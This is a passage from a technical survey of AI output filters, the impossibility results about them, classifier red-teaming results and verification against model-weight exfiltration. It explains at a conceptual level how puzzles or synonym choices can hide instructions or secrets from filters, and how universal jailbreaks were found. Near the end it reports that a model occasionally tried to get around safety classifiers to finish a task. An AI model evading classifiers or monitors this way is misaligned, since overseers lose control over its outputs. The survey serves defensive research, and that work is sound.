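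Glukhov and colleagues argue that, in the extreme case, a filter that permits even two different answers lets a user extract a prohibited text one bit at a time, if the model is capable enough and nothing blocks the requests. Only a filter that always returned the same answer could rule this out. They are more cautious about the risk in practice. A user who can put the letters of a recipe in the right order already has the recipe, so getting the letters from a model adds nothing. The danger lies in parts that contain knowledge the user lacks, when the plan for assembling them is easy to find. They think this risk has to be assessed case by case.

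They conclude that providers should treat filtering as a security problem and add ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring. Monitoring is difficult in a confidential service. To detect that five harmless requests add up to something dangerous, the service has to store the first four, which would break Lampson's rule and most privacy promises. The filter's enclave could keep a history for each user, but that history would be another secret to protect.

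### Filters with less computing power than the model

An output classifier is usually much smaller than the model it checks. Researchers can use cryptography to study whether this difference alone makes some attacks undetectable. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove several results on this question in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, most of them about filters that read the user's prompt. They published a revised version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, in 2026.

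The main tool is the time-lock puzzle, which someone can create quickly but others can solve only with a set amount of computation. In the best-known version, the solver has to square a number *t* times, dividing by a large number *n* after each squaring and keeping the remainder. The puzzle's maker can take a shortcut by using the two primes whose product is *n*. As far as cryptographers know, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, so extra processors do not help.

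Intuitively, an attacker can hide an instruction in a prompt because an innocent request can be phrased in an enormous number of ways. The attacker lets a locked puzzle determine the phrasing, so the prompt still reads like an ordinary one. The model has enough time to open the puzzle and recover the instruction, but a much faster filter cannot open the puzzle in time or even detect it.

Ball and colleagues' results differ in what the filter may do and what the proof has to assume:

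| Filter | Computing power of the filter | Cryptographic assumption | What else the result needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads prompts | Much less than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist | A model that opens such puzzles and obeys them |
| Reads prompts | Any practical amount, even more than the model's | One-way functions exist | A secret key that the model shares with the attacker |
| Reads prompts | Any practical amount, even more than the model's | Public-key encryption exists | A model with a public key that the attacker uses |
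| Reads prompts and answers | Any practical amount, even more than the model's | Time-lock puzzles exist | A measure of harm that neither the model nor the filter can consult |

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to reverse, and most cryptographers believe such functions exist. "Any practical amount" means polynomial time, the limit theorists usually place on an attacker who cannot break encryption.

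The result for weaker filters thus concerns input filters. It also requires the filter to have far less computing power than the model. If opening the puzzle takes about *t* steps, the proof covers filters that run in far fewer than *t*^ε steps, for some unspecified ε between 0 and 1, so a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power is not necessarily covered. The theorem shows that a vulnerable model exists, not that every model is vulnerable, and Ball and colleagues admit in the 2025 version that this model may behave in a contrived way. In the 2026 version, they answer that an outside body imposing a filter needs it to work on every model, whatever its internals, so one counterexample is enough. That seems right for a regulator certifying a filter for general use. A company that trained the model itself has less reason for alarm, unless it suspects that someone has tampered with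 the model.

The result for output filters is stronger in one way, since it holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. But it applies only where harm is difficult to recognise. Ball and colleagues point out that if a filter could easily determine whether an answer is harmful, building the filter would be trivial. They therefore suppose that harm is determined by a separate measure, which can be thought of as the answer's long-term effect on the world. Their example is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding clients with certain characteristics. Plainly written instructions for a weapon are different, because an expert can recognise them on reading.

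In *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026), Villa, Kohno and colleagues criticise this part of the proof for changing both the model and the measure of harm. The new model embeds a secret message in its answer, and the new measure counts the answer as harmful because it contains the message. They call this a covert channel between the model and the measure, which the filter cannot detect, though in Lampson's terms the answer would be a legitimate channel that the model misuses. They add that such a model would fail their basic requirement of completeness, which is that a system should give acceptable answers when nobody is attacking it.

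The criticism limits where the theorem applies but doesn't refute it. Ball and colleagues note that an easier puzzle would make the harm quicker to measure, though the theorem would then cover only faster filters. A recipient working with the model could then measure the harm. This case is worth taking seriously when the model itself is under suspicion, because a filter has seconds to reach a decision and the recipient may have weeks.

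Villa and colleagues also sketch a proof of a more encouraging theorem. They combine a "creative" system that proposes answers with a "boring" one that accepts or rejects them. If each meets its own criterion even under attack, the combination meets both. Designers could therefore build and test the two parts separately. However, the theorem assumes a secure filter and gives no method for building one. Villa and colleagues describe their filter as about as complex as the model and, citing Ball and colleagues, suggest this may be unavoidable.

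A filter that large would be slow and expensive. Ball and colleagues also ask how anyone would ensure that the filter itself was trustworthy, and why an operator who had it would still want the untrusted model.

These impossibility results may be avoidable, because they all concern filters that see only text. Glukhov and colleagues explicitly exclude methods that use a model's internal activity, and Ball and colleagues conclude that auditors should have access to weights and other internals. A classifier in the model's own enclave could read the internal activity without showing the weights to any person. A separate enclave would protect the classifier from a compromised model server, but the classifier would then normally receive only the text. The theorems do not establish whether reading the internals would be enough.

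### From worst cases to failure rates

Quanta Magazine covered this research in *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), writing that such systems "can never be completely safe". In June 2026 NIST, the US standards agency, announced a proof by its scientist Apostol Vassilev that no finite set of guardrails withstands every hostile prompt. The proof is modelled on Gödel's incompleteness theorems.

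These proofs are about guarantees and don't establish how often a filter fails. Even if some prompt can always get through, the filter might miss half of all attempts or one in a billion. The failure rate depends on which attempts people make, how much effort they invest and how good the classifier is, so estimating it requires testing. Vassilev recommends that developers search constantly for new attacks, update the guardrails against each one and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make a new attack take more resources than attackers have.

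A filter can also avoid the hardest judgements by rejecting whatever it cannot interpret. A filter that passes only readable prose would stop strongly encrypted text, which looks like noise. The same rule could block compressed files, unusual programming languages and human languages that the classifier handles poorly. It would not catch a message that the model had hidden in fluent prose, the case Ball and colleagues constructed.

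Glukhov and colleagues propose an extreme version of this idea, in which the provider approves a fixed collection of templates, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]", and the system may return nothing else. A classifier picks the most suitable template, and other software can fill in the blanks. Because the collection is small, the provider can check every template in advance. The templates restrict answers in the same way that Lampson's standard form restricts bills. With *N* templates, the choice of template carries at most log₂ *N* bits. A collection of 1,024 allows at most 10 bits per answer, so a dishonest model would need at least 26 answers to leak a 256-bit key through the choice of template alone. Anything the model writes into the blanks can carry additional bits.

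This approach could work for an email assistant but not for a general chatbot, and Glukhov and colleagues accept that the filter would reject many safe answers. If the provider also restricted prompts to templates and made the model's output predictable, a lookup table could replace the model.

Filters work better when the exact text to block is known in advance. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a filter that searched each response for a fixed set of known secrets let none through in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the comparison eventually failed. If the attacks were independent and typical, this puts the true leak rate below about 0.02% with 95% confidence. But the filter only had to match a short list of exact values, not interpret the meaning of a paragraph, and a plain text match would miss a secret that the model had rewritten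 in another form.

### When refusal training and the filter miss the same attempts

Providers seldom rely on a filter alone. They also train the model to refuse prohibited requests, and it is tempting to multiply the two miss rates. Whether this is legitimate depends on whether the two layers fail on the same attempts. The chance that both miss is:

P(both miss) = P(refusal training misses) × P(filter misses, given that refusal training missed)

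Suppose that refusal training and an output filter each miss 5% of attempts. If their failures are independent, 0.25% of attempts (5% × 5%) get past both. If the filter misses 60% of the attempts that got past refusal training, 3% (5% × 60%) get past both, which is twelve times as many.

Separate tests of the two layers would not reveal the difference. Imagine that testers make 10,000 attempts and record what each layer would do on its own:

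| Result | Independent failures | Overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 25 | 300 |
| Only refusal training misses | 475 | 200 |
| Only the filter misses | 475 | 200 |
| Neither misses | 9,025 | 9,300 |

In both columns, each layer misses 500 attempts, or 5%. A provider that tested the layers separately and multiplied their miss rates would report 0.25% in both cases. The provider can find the true figure only by testing the filter on answers the model gave after its refusal training failed.

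If each attempt had an independent 0.25% chance of success, an attacker would need about 277 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once. At 3%, the attacker would need only about 23. Real attackers learn from their failures and would probably need fewer.

There are good reasons to expect the filter and the model's safety training to fail on some of the same requests. Villa and colleagues note that safety training often covers only a few common languages and ordinary text, while the model can interpret much more. A request in an unfamiliar format can therefore get past the training, and a classifier trained on similar examples may have the same gap. The overlap should be smaller if the user disguises the request but the model answers in plain language, because the filter then has ordinary text to classify, and larger if the answer is disguised too.

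A small experiment by Ball and colleagues (2026) gives some idea of how large such a conditional rate can be. They ran 1,097 jailbreak prompts, which are written to defeat a model's safeguards, through two small public filters and three models that others had fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. The same filter checked the prompt and then the answer. Of the prompts that passed the first check, between 59% and 90% led to answers that also passed the second.

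The models had little or no refusal training left, so these results don't measure its effect. Some of the answers that passed may also have been harmless, which would make the filters look worse than they were. Still, one filter passed 34% of the prompts and then 59% to 67% of the answers to those prompts. If the second check had been as effective as the first and independent of it, about 12% of attempts would have passed both, but 20% to 23% did.

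Attestation does not belong in this multiplication, because it never examines an answer and so has no miss rate of its own. Lampson drew a similar distinction in 1973, when he observed that a service may "not perform as advertised" even after the system has prevented all unauthorised access. Attestation affects only *d*, the chance that someone has disabled the filter. If *r* is the miss rate of refusal training and *c* the share of those misses that a working filter also misses, then the share of attempts that succeed is:

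*r* × ( *d* + (1 − *d*) × *c* )

Proving that a filter is in place is more valuable when the filter is better. If *r* is 5% and *c* is 60%, a disabled filter lets through 5% of attempts and a working one 3%. A *d* of 1% raises the 3% to only 3.02%, so removing the remaining doubt about the filter's presence gains almost nothing. With a better filter, where *c* is 5%, the same *d* raises the result from 0.25% to about 0.30%, an increase of nearly a fifth.

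## Tests of output classifiers against users seeking prohibited content

The result of that calculation depends heavily on *c*, the share of attempts that a working filter misses after refusal training has missed them, which can only be measured by testing. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which has published two generations of a classifier system along with its tests of them. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) provides an outside check. Its red team tests the safeguards of the large AI companies by trying to get past them.

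### Building a production classifier

The developer starts by writing a policy that lists, in ordinary language, the kinds of content to block and allow. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call theirs a constitution. Their chemistry example blocks help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, and allows questions about common medications, household chemicals and school chemistry. They consider the list of permitted content essential for limiting wrongful refusals.

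A policy for hacking is harder to write because defenders and attackers do much of the same work. Anthropic has published its categories for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as ransomware. They should also block "high-risk dual use", such as penetration testing, because they can't verify that the user has permission to attack the system. They often allow lower-risk work, such as scanning public systems, and should always allow debugging and patching. The policy also blocks searches for software flaws that other widely available models could not find. The correct label for the same answer can therefore change when a competitor releases a better model.

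The developer then needs examples, but few companies have many real conversations about making nerve agents. Sharma and colleagues therefore had a model without refusal training write questions in each category, with both harmful and harmless answers. They made more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. Another process generated new attacks. For ordinary harmless conversations, they used material from contractors rather than production data.

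They trained one language model on these examples to judge prompts and another to judge answers. The output classifier gives a new score after every token. If *p*ₜ is its score after *t* tokens, *p*ₜ estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, given only the part written so far. Training penalises the gap between *p*ₜ and the correct label at every position, which rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful answer early. The service stops the answer at the first token where

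*p*ₜ > *θ*,

with *θ* as the threshold. A single high score is enough to end the answer, however low the later scores would have been. Sharma and colleagues therefore shifted gradually during training from the score at each token to the highest score so far, which is what matters in use.

The thresholds were set at the combination that caught the most attacks while keeping wrongful refusals under fixed limits. One limit allowed wrongful refusals to rise by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a more cautious approach, a deliberate "safety margin" in which the classifiers block requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through.

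### Reading the policy at run time

A trained classifier has its policy built into its weights, so changing the policy usually requires new examples and more training. A reasoning model can instead take the policy as input along with the text and work out whether the text breaks it. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates two such models, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, whose weights anyone can download.

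OpenAI ran three tests. In the internal test, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if it labelled the text correctly under every policy. The other two used public collections of labelled text and measured F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of violations that the model flags.

| Model | All policies correct | F1, OpenAI's 2022 set | F1, ToxicChat |
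|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| Safety Reasoner, OpenAI's internal model | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, without the extra training | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b, without the extra training | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

A model can score 46.3% and still get most individual decisions right. For example, a model that was right 93% of the time on each of ten independent policies would get all ten right only 48% of the time. The smaller model does nearly as well as the larger one, which helps when a filter has to fit into an enclave beside a large model.

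OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, especially on complex risks. It says the model can also take a lot of time and computation, but gives no figures for either. OpenAI uses smaller, faster classifiers to choose which content its own Safety Reasoner examines, and sometimes lets the user see an answer while the check is still running.

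Sharma and colleagues more directly compared three classifiers made by prompting Claude 3.5 Sonnet with classifiers trained from the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks, added fewer refusals and cost less to run. The comparison dates from early 2025, and reasoning models have improved since. OpenAI's tests don't establish whether the result still holds, because they measure agreement with human labels, not resistance to people trying to fool the classifier. OpenAI's report also includes jailbreak tests, but they treat gpt-oss-safeguard as a chatbot, a use OpenAI advises against.

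In an enclave, the measurement would have to cover the policy file as well as the classifier's weights.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype before they had a version fit for use. They invited 405 people to a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws, and estimate that 183 were active. Participants tried to make Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guarded by the prototype, answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They knew how the system worked and could earn up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak.

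Testers mainly looked for a universal jailbreak, one approach that works on nearly all the questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that this kind would help a novice most, since making a weapon takes many steps and a novice can't tell which answers are wrong. An automated grader compared each answer with one from the same kind of model without safeguards, and counted it as a success if it contained at least half the detail.

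Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent about 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). None of the 113 reports the participants submitted answered all ten questions, although nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

One reported attempt to obtain prohibited content at first seemed to succeed completely. The output classifier had in fact flagged the answer, but a programming error in the release rule let users receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag. Attestation would not have revealed this error.

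The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for practical deployment. The bounty did not penalize refusals of harmless requests, so a filter could do better in it by refusing more.

These testers never tried the version with usable refusal rates. Sharma and colleagues retrained that version on a policy limited to chemical weapons and tested it with about 10,000 machine-generated attacks. The classifiers reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They raised refusals on a sample of 5,000 real conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, which was too few to be statistically significant. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. A similar system with the broader weapons policy wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic, so covering more subjects noticeably increased wrongful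 refusals.

These results give rough values for *c*. If 86% of attacks get past refusal training and 4.4% get past everything, the classifiers miss about 5% of what reaches them. Sharma and colleagues also replayed a sample of the bounty participants' prompts with different layers switched on. Refusal training alone let through 14%, adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%, so *c* is near 4% for the two classifiers together. The output classifier missed a quarter of the attacks that had passed the other layers. Its miss rate would probably have been lower on an unscreened sample, because the attacks that reached it had already evaded the input classifier, which was trained on similar data.

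In February 2025 Anthropic opened a model guarded by classifiers to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The update to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people made more than 300,000 attempts over about 3,700 hours. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged one of the four jailbreaks to be universal and another borderline. The company points out that the demo was easier than a real attack because an automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was good enough, and because Anthropic neither changed the classifiers during the week nor investigated users who kept triggering them, as it could have in a live service.

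### Constitutional Classifiers++

In the original design, one classifier read only the prompt and the other read only the answer, so the system could miss exchanges that look harmless unless the two are read together. Its successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it and can also use the prompt. The strictest impossibility result for semantic filtering covers only filters that ignore the prompt, so it does not apply to this system.

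The exchange classifier used 50% more computation than the earlier pair of classifiers. To reduce this, Cunningham and colleagues first screened exchanges with a classifier that uses less computation, and passed only the suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. About 10% of traffic reached this second stage. The first classifier can raise many false alarms because each one only adds some computation, and the user never notices it.

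The largest saving came from a linear probe, a very simple classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. At each token it computes

*p*ₜ = σ( *w* · *a*ₜ + *b* ),

where *a*ₜ is a long list of numbers from the model's layers, *w* and *b* are learned weights, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The model has to compute *a*ₜ anyway, so the probe adds only one weighted sum per token. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, against about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. They average the probe's scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't stop an answer.

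In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier trained from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then judges those exchanges by combining the two raw scores, weighted 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier. The combination did better than either part alone on about 7,000 recorded attack attempts. The probe's scores were also less correlated with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores were with each other. This is evidence on the question that the impossibility theorems left open. Access to the model's internals seems to make the layers' failures overlap less, at least on attacks that people had already tried.

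Cunningham and colleagues had paid red-teamers test each stage with eight questions about weapons. They call an attack high-risk if it gets sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight, and universal if it gets such answers to all eight.

| System | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Universal attacks | Live traffic flagged | Cost relative to the old pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output pair | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100% |
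| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None in the bounty | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.050% | 3.5% |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that an estimated 1,736 hours of testing produced one high-risk attack on the final system, which took 30 hours to find. It also reports that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

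The cost figures are impressive, but the improvement in robustness is less certain. The discovery rate fell from 0.019 high-risk attacks per thousand attempts to 0.005, but the second rate is based on a single attack. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the final system would run from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the old system's rate. The systems also guarded different Claude models, and the questions and payment rules changed partway through the series. The table's "none" for universal jailbreaks of the two-stage version covers only bounty participants. According to a footnote, experts outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for that version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

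The 0.05% figure comes from a December 2025 shadow deployment, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on it. Anthropic's summary describes the figure as the refusal rate on harmless queries. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries flagged, which would include any harmful ones. Under either definition, the false positive rate can't have been much above 0.05%.

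Some jailbreaks also make the model's answers less accurate. Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to ordinary questions from GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and Claude Opus 4's score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. A novice who got past the filter this way would receive more wrong answers and might not recognise them. But the difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

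### Results from 2026

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, which AISI published in February 2026, reports that an automated attack produced universal jailbreaks against both Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The attack took months to develop and hundreds of thousands of queries to run. AISI ran it against OpenAI on accounts exempt from bans, and says the repeated flags would probably have got a standard account banned. Anthropic and OpenAI have both added countermeasures. AISI doubts that better classifiers alone would solve the problem and recommends looking for suspicious patterns across many requests, which is difficult when the service is designed not to retain them.

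AISI says it has found jailbreaks for every model it has tested, though some safeguards now take much more time and skill to defeat. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for hacking, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competitor. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers it. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, this happened in under 5% of sessions, and more than 1,000 hours of testing had not produced a universal jailbreak. Anthropic later said that thousands of hours of testing, including work by the US government and AISI, had still not produced one at that point.

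Researchers at Amazon found a narrower bypass within days of the release. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write an exploit. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on the model, and Anthropic suspended it for everyone until 1 July. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and found that many weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all of those it tried could write the same exploit. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it has some outside support. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's response was out of proportion to the findings (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

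Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company admits that this classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't say how much more often. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, so it is little evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

Part of the dispute was about what should count as a bypass. Anthropic has since proposed rating jailbreaks from 0 to 4 for severity, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets a 0 regardless of its other scores. On this scale, a well-defended model could have many bypasses but few serious ones. But the rating depends on what other models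 can do, and the company and its critics may disagree about that.

The biology classifier, by contrast, blocked too much. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, the classifier blocked almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones about symptoms and lab results. In August 2026, the company rewrote the policy with expert advice, generated new training data and retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In its tests, about 85% fewer biology requests went to the weaker model, though questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go there. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no miss rate from before or after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether, or by how much, the change reduced protection.

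### Why most flags can be wrong

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 950 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones each day.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
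|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 9,989,001 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 10,949 | 9,989,051 | 10,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,949 flags are correct, or about 9%. In general, if *π* is the share of requests that are harmful, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is:

*πs* / ( *πs* + (1 − *π*) *f* )

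Because harmful requests are so rare here (*π* is tiny), the false positive rate *f* affects the share of flags that are correct far more than the detection rate *s* does. Catching every harmful request would raise that share only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Halving *f* to 0.05% would raise it to 16%, and lowering *f* to 0.01% would raise it to about half. For nine out of ten flags to be correct, *f* would have to be about 0.001%.

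The consequences depend on how the service responds to a flag. Blocking one answer annoys a user, and sending the request to a weaker model annoys them less. If every request came from a different person, banning every flagged account would punish more than ten innocent people for each guilty one. Staff would need 365 hours a day to read the flags at two minutes each, which is about 46 people on eight-hour shifts. This is a good reason to have a second, more accurate classifier check the flags before anyone acts on them.

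The 50 misses are harder to deal with because they aren't flagged. Someone reading unflagged requests at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one. A company therefore can't learn its miss rate by sampling its traffic and has to rely on red-teaming, where it knows which requests are harmful because it asked people to write them.

### How far the results extend

Red-teaming results depend on who the testers are, what they ask about and how much effort they make. In the 2025 bounty, testers got past the classifier on the hardest question in four reports and on the easiest in more than 30, so a different choice of ten questions could have changed the result. Anthropic's weapons tests also don't directly measure how well a filter would stop fraud or the leak of a customer's records.

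Effort is hard to compare because hours vary so much in quality. Public attempts on the original system produced one universal jailbreak in 3,700 hours, and AISI then automated the search. Sharma and colleagues note that their participants were paid once an answer reached half the detail of one from an unguarded model, which gave them little reason to look for something better. A government weapons programme would have more money and patience. However, bounty participants got feedback on their answers that a real attacker wouldn't have, and many of their best scores came from exploiting the grader, so some of those answers were probably much less useful than their scores suggest.

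Sharma and colleagues also try to connect their results to actual harm by modeling weapon development as a series of steps. They give the attacker a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful participant. If every step needed a detailed answer, the chance of completing ten steps would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They present the model as an illustration and state that it assumes the steps are independent. That assumption is weak, since a universal jailbreak works on all the steps at once.

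The design of these tests can also make their results misleading. In an AISI case study on monitors of AI systems, the choice of attack strategy alone could undermine a claim that a monitor was reliable. All the tests above also assume that the user is the adversary, but Anthropic reports that its model Opus 5 itself occasionally tried to get around safety classifiers during internal use, apparently to finish the task it had been given.

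### The same classifier inside an enclave

A classifier gives the same text the same score whether or not it runs in an enclave, so these results should also hold in an enclave if the weights, policy and threshold are the same. Attestation can show a customer that they match. A provider could reasonably publish red-teaming results with the hash of the exact classifier it tested, though Anthropic's reports don't do this.

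The probe should run in the model's own enclave, where it has access to the model's internal activity. The larger classifier could run in a separate enclave and would need to see only the exchanges the probe flags, about one in twenty. But an attacker who took over the model server could make the probe report low scores, and the second enclave would never receive the exchanges it ought to stop. Protecting against a compromised server would require sending every answer to the second enclave, which would give up much of the saving in computation.

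The greater difficulty is maintaining the classifier. An enclave can safely report how many answers it flagged, but the operator can't read them to see which flags were wrong. Anthropic had to learn that its biology classifier was blocking questions about lab results before it could fix the problem. In a private service, it would depend on users' complaints to find such errors, and users who received dangerous answers would not complain.

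Developers can do part of the work on a classifier without seeing traffic, since the training examples are synthetic and the harmless conversations can come from contractors. Public data is an imperfect substitute for the rest. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of their old pair of classifiers and of the exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, but the two systems flagged 0.073% and 0.038% of live traffic. Both rates were below the target, so the error was harmless this time. Developers could detect such an error even in an enclave by counting flags, but they could not tell from the count that the classifier had started to miss a new kind of attack. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that training data closer to production traffic might improve their classifiers, but a fully private service would have trouble collecting it.

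None of these studies measures how much worse a classifier becomes when its operator can't see the traffic. A company could test this by giving two teams copies of the same classifier to maintain for several months, letting one team read flagged conversations and the other see only counts and complaints. It could then red-team both versions.

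## Tests with the model or its server as the adversary

An output filter that recognised every prohibited text and never flagged a harmless one would still let secrets out, because a sender can hide them in the choice between interchangeable words. For example, a user might ask a hosted model how to care for a house plant. The answer advises the user to "start" by moving the plant to a "bright" spot and to water it "every" week, but it could equally have used "begin", "sunny" and "each". If the sender and the recipient have agreed that each of the first three words stands for 0 and each alternative for 1, the sentence carries three bits, and 86 such sentences carry a 256-bit encryption key. All eight versions give the same harmless advice, so a filter that looks for prohibited meaning has nothing to flag.

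Hiding a message inside an ordinary one is called steganography. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) explains that filters that examine the form of a text also struggle to detect it. Pattern rules can flag long runs of digits, and a perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how surprising a text is. Both would catch model weights sent as plain numbers, but an attacker can keep the text unsurprising by encoding the weights in choices between natural synonyms. The paper also cites a 2002 theorem showing that, if one-way functions exist, no efficient test of the text alone can reliably detect every such scheme, though a scheme that escapes detection may be slow to run.

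A hidden message in a model's output could come from either the server or the model. At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the server's software draws one at random. An attacker who controls that software can instead pick tokens that encode a message, without changing the model. A capable model could also write the coded message itself on a server that works correctly. An auditor can look for tampering by comparing the server's answers with what an untampered server would have produced, but this comparison can't reveal a message the model wrote itself, because the answers would not differ. Most measurements so far concern tampered servers.

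### Repeating the server's work

Rinberg and colleagues use inference verification, in which a trusted machine recomputes a sample of a server's answers to check that they came from the stated model and settings. They describe the contest between the attacker and the verifier as a game:

1. The attacker's two halves, one inside the server and one outside, agree on a code.
2. The inside half receives a random string of *n* bits, which stands for the weights, and the seed, a number that determines all the random draws for one answer.
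3. The inside half writes an answer of limited length.
4. A warden examines the seed and the answer. If it flags the answer, the attacker loses.
5. Otherwise, the outside half tries to reconstruct the string, and wins only if every bit is right.

A warden is secure at level (*α*, *ε*) if it flags at most a share *α* of honest answers and if, for every attacker,

P(attacker wins) − 2⁻ⁿ ≤ *ε*,

where 2⁻ⁿ is the chance of guessing the whole string. The definition says nothing about an attacker who is willing to be caught. It limits how much an attacker can send while staying unnoticed.

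In the proposed system, the server that receives users' requests logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server picks a random sample from the log, runs it through a trusted copy of the model, and reports large discrepancies to the security team. If 1% of messages carry hidden data, a sample of about 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one.

Checking an answer takes less work than writing it. The verifier already has the whole answer, so it can feed the prompt and answer to the model together and get the predictions for every position in one pass. Rinberg and colleagues put the gain in throughput at three to ten times. The verifier also judges each token given the tokens that the server actually sent before it, so a single harmless difference doesn't spoil the comparison. If the verifier wrote its own answer and chose "begin" where the server had chosen "start",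 the two texts could differ from there on.

The system depends on strong assumptions. The attacker must have no side channel, such as the timing of replies, and must be unable to influence the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will check. The verifier and the log must be intact, and every outgoing message must correspond to a request. Enclaves could support several of these assumptions, and Rinberg and colleagues suggest running the verifier in one. But the system must keep users' prompts and answers at least until the verifier has sampled them, which is awkward for a service that promises not to keep them.

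### Harmless differences

A verifier can't treat every mismatch between two runs as a sign of cheating, because honest runs can produce different text even when the service always picks the most probable token, which should remove all randomness. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports a test in which 1,000 runs of the same prompt through a large Qwen model gave 80 different outputs.

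The cause is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, because each 4 is lost in rounding, but 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. GPUs add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is processing. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores.

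Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, developed the method that Rinberg and colleagues use to allow for this. It works with a common way of drawing tokens, in which the server adds random noise to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total:

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ

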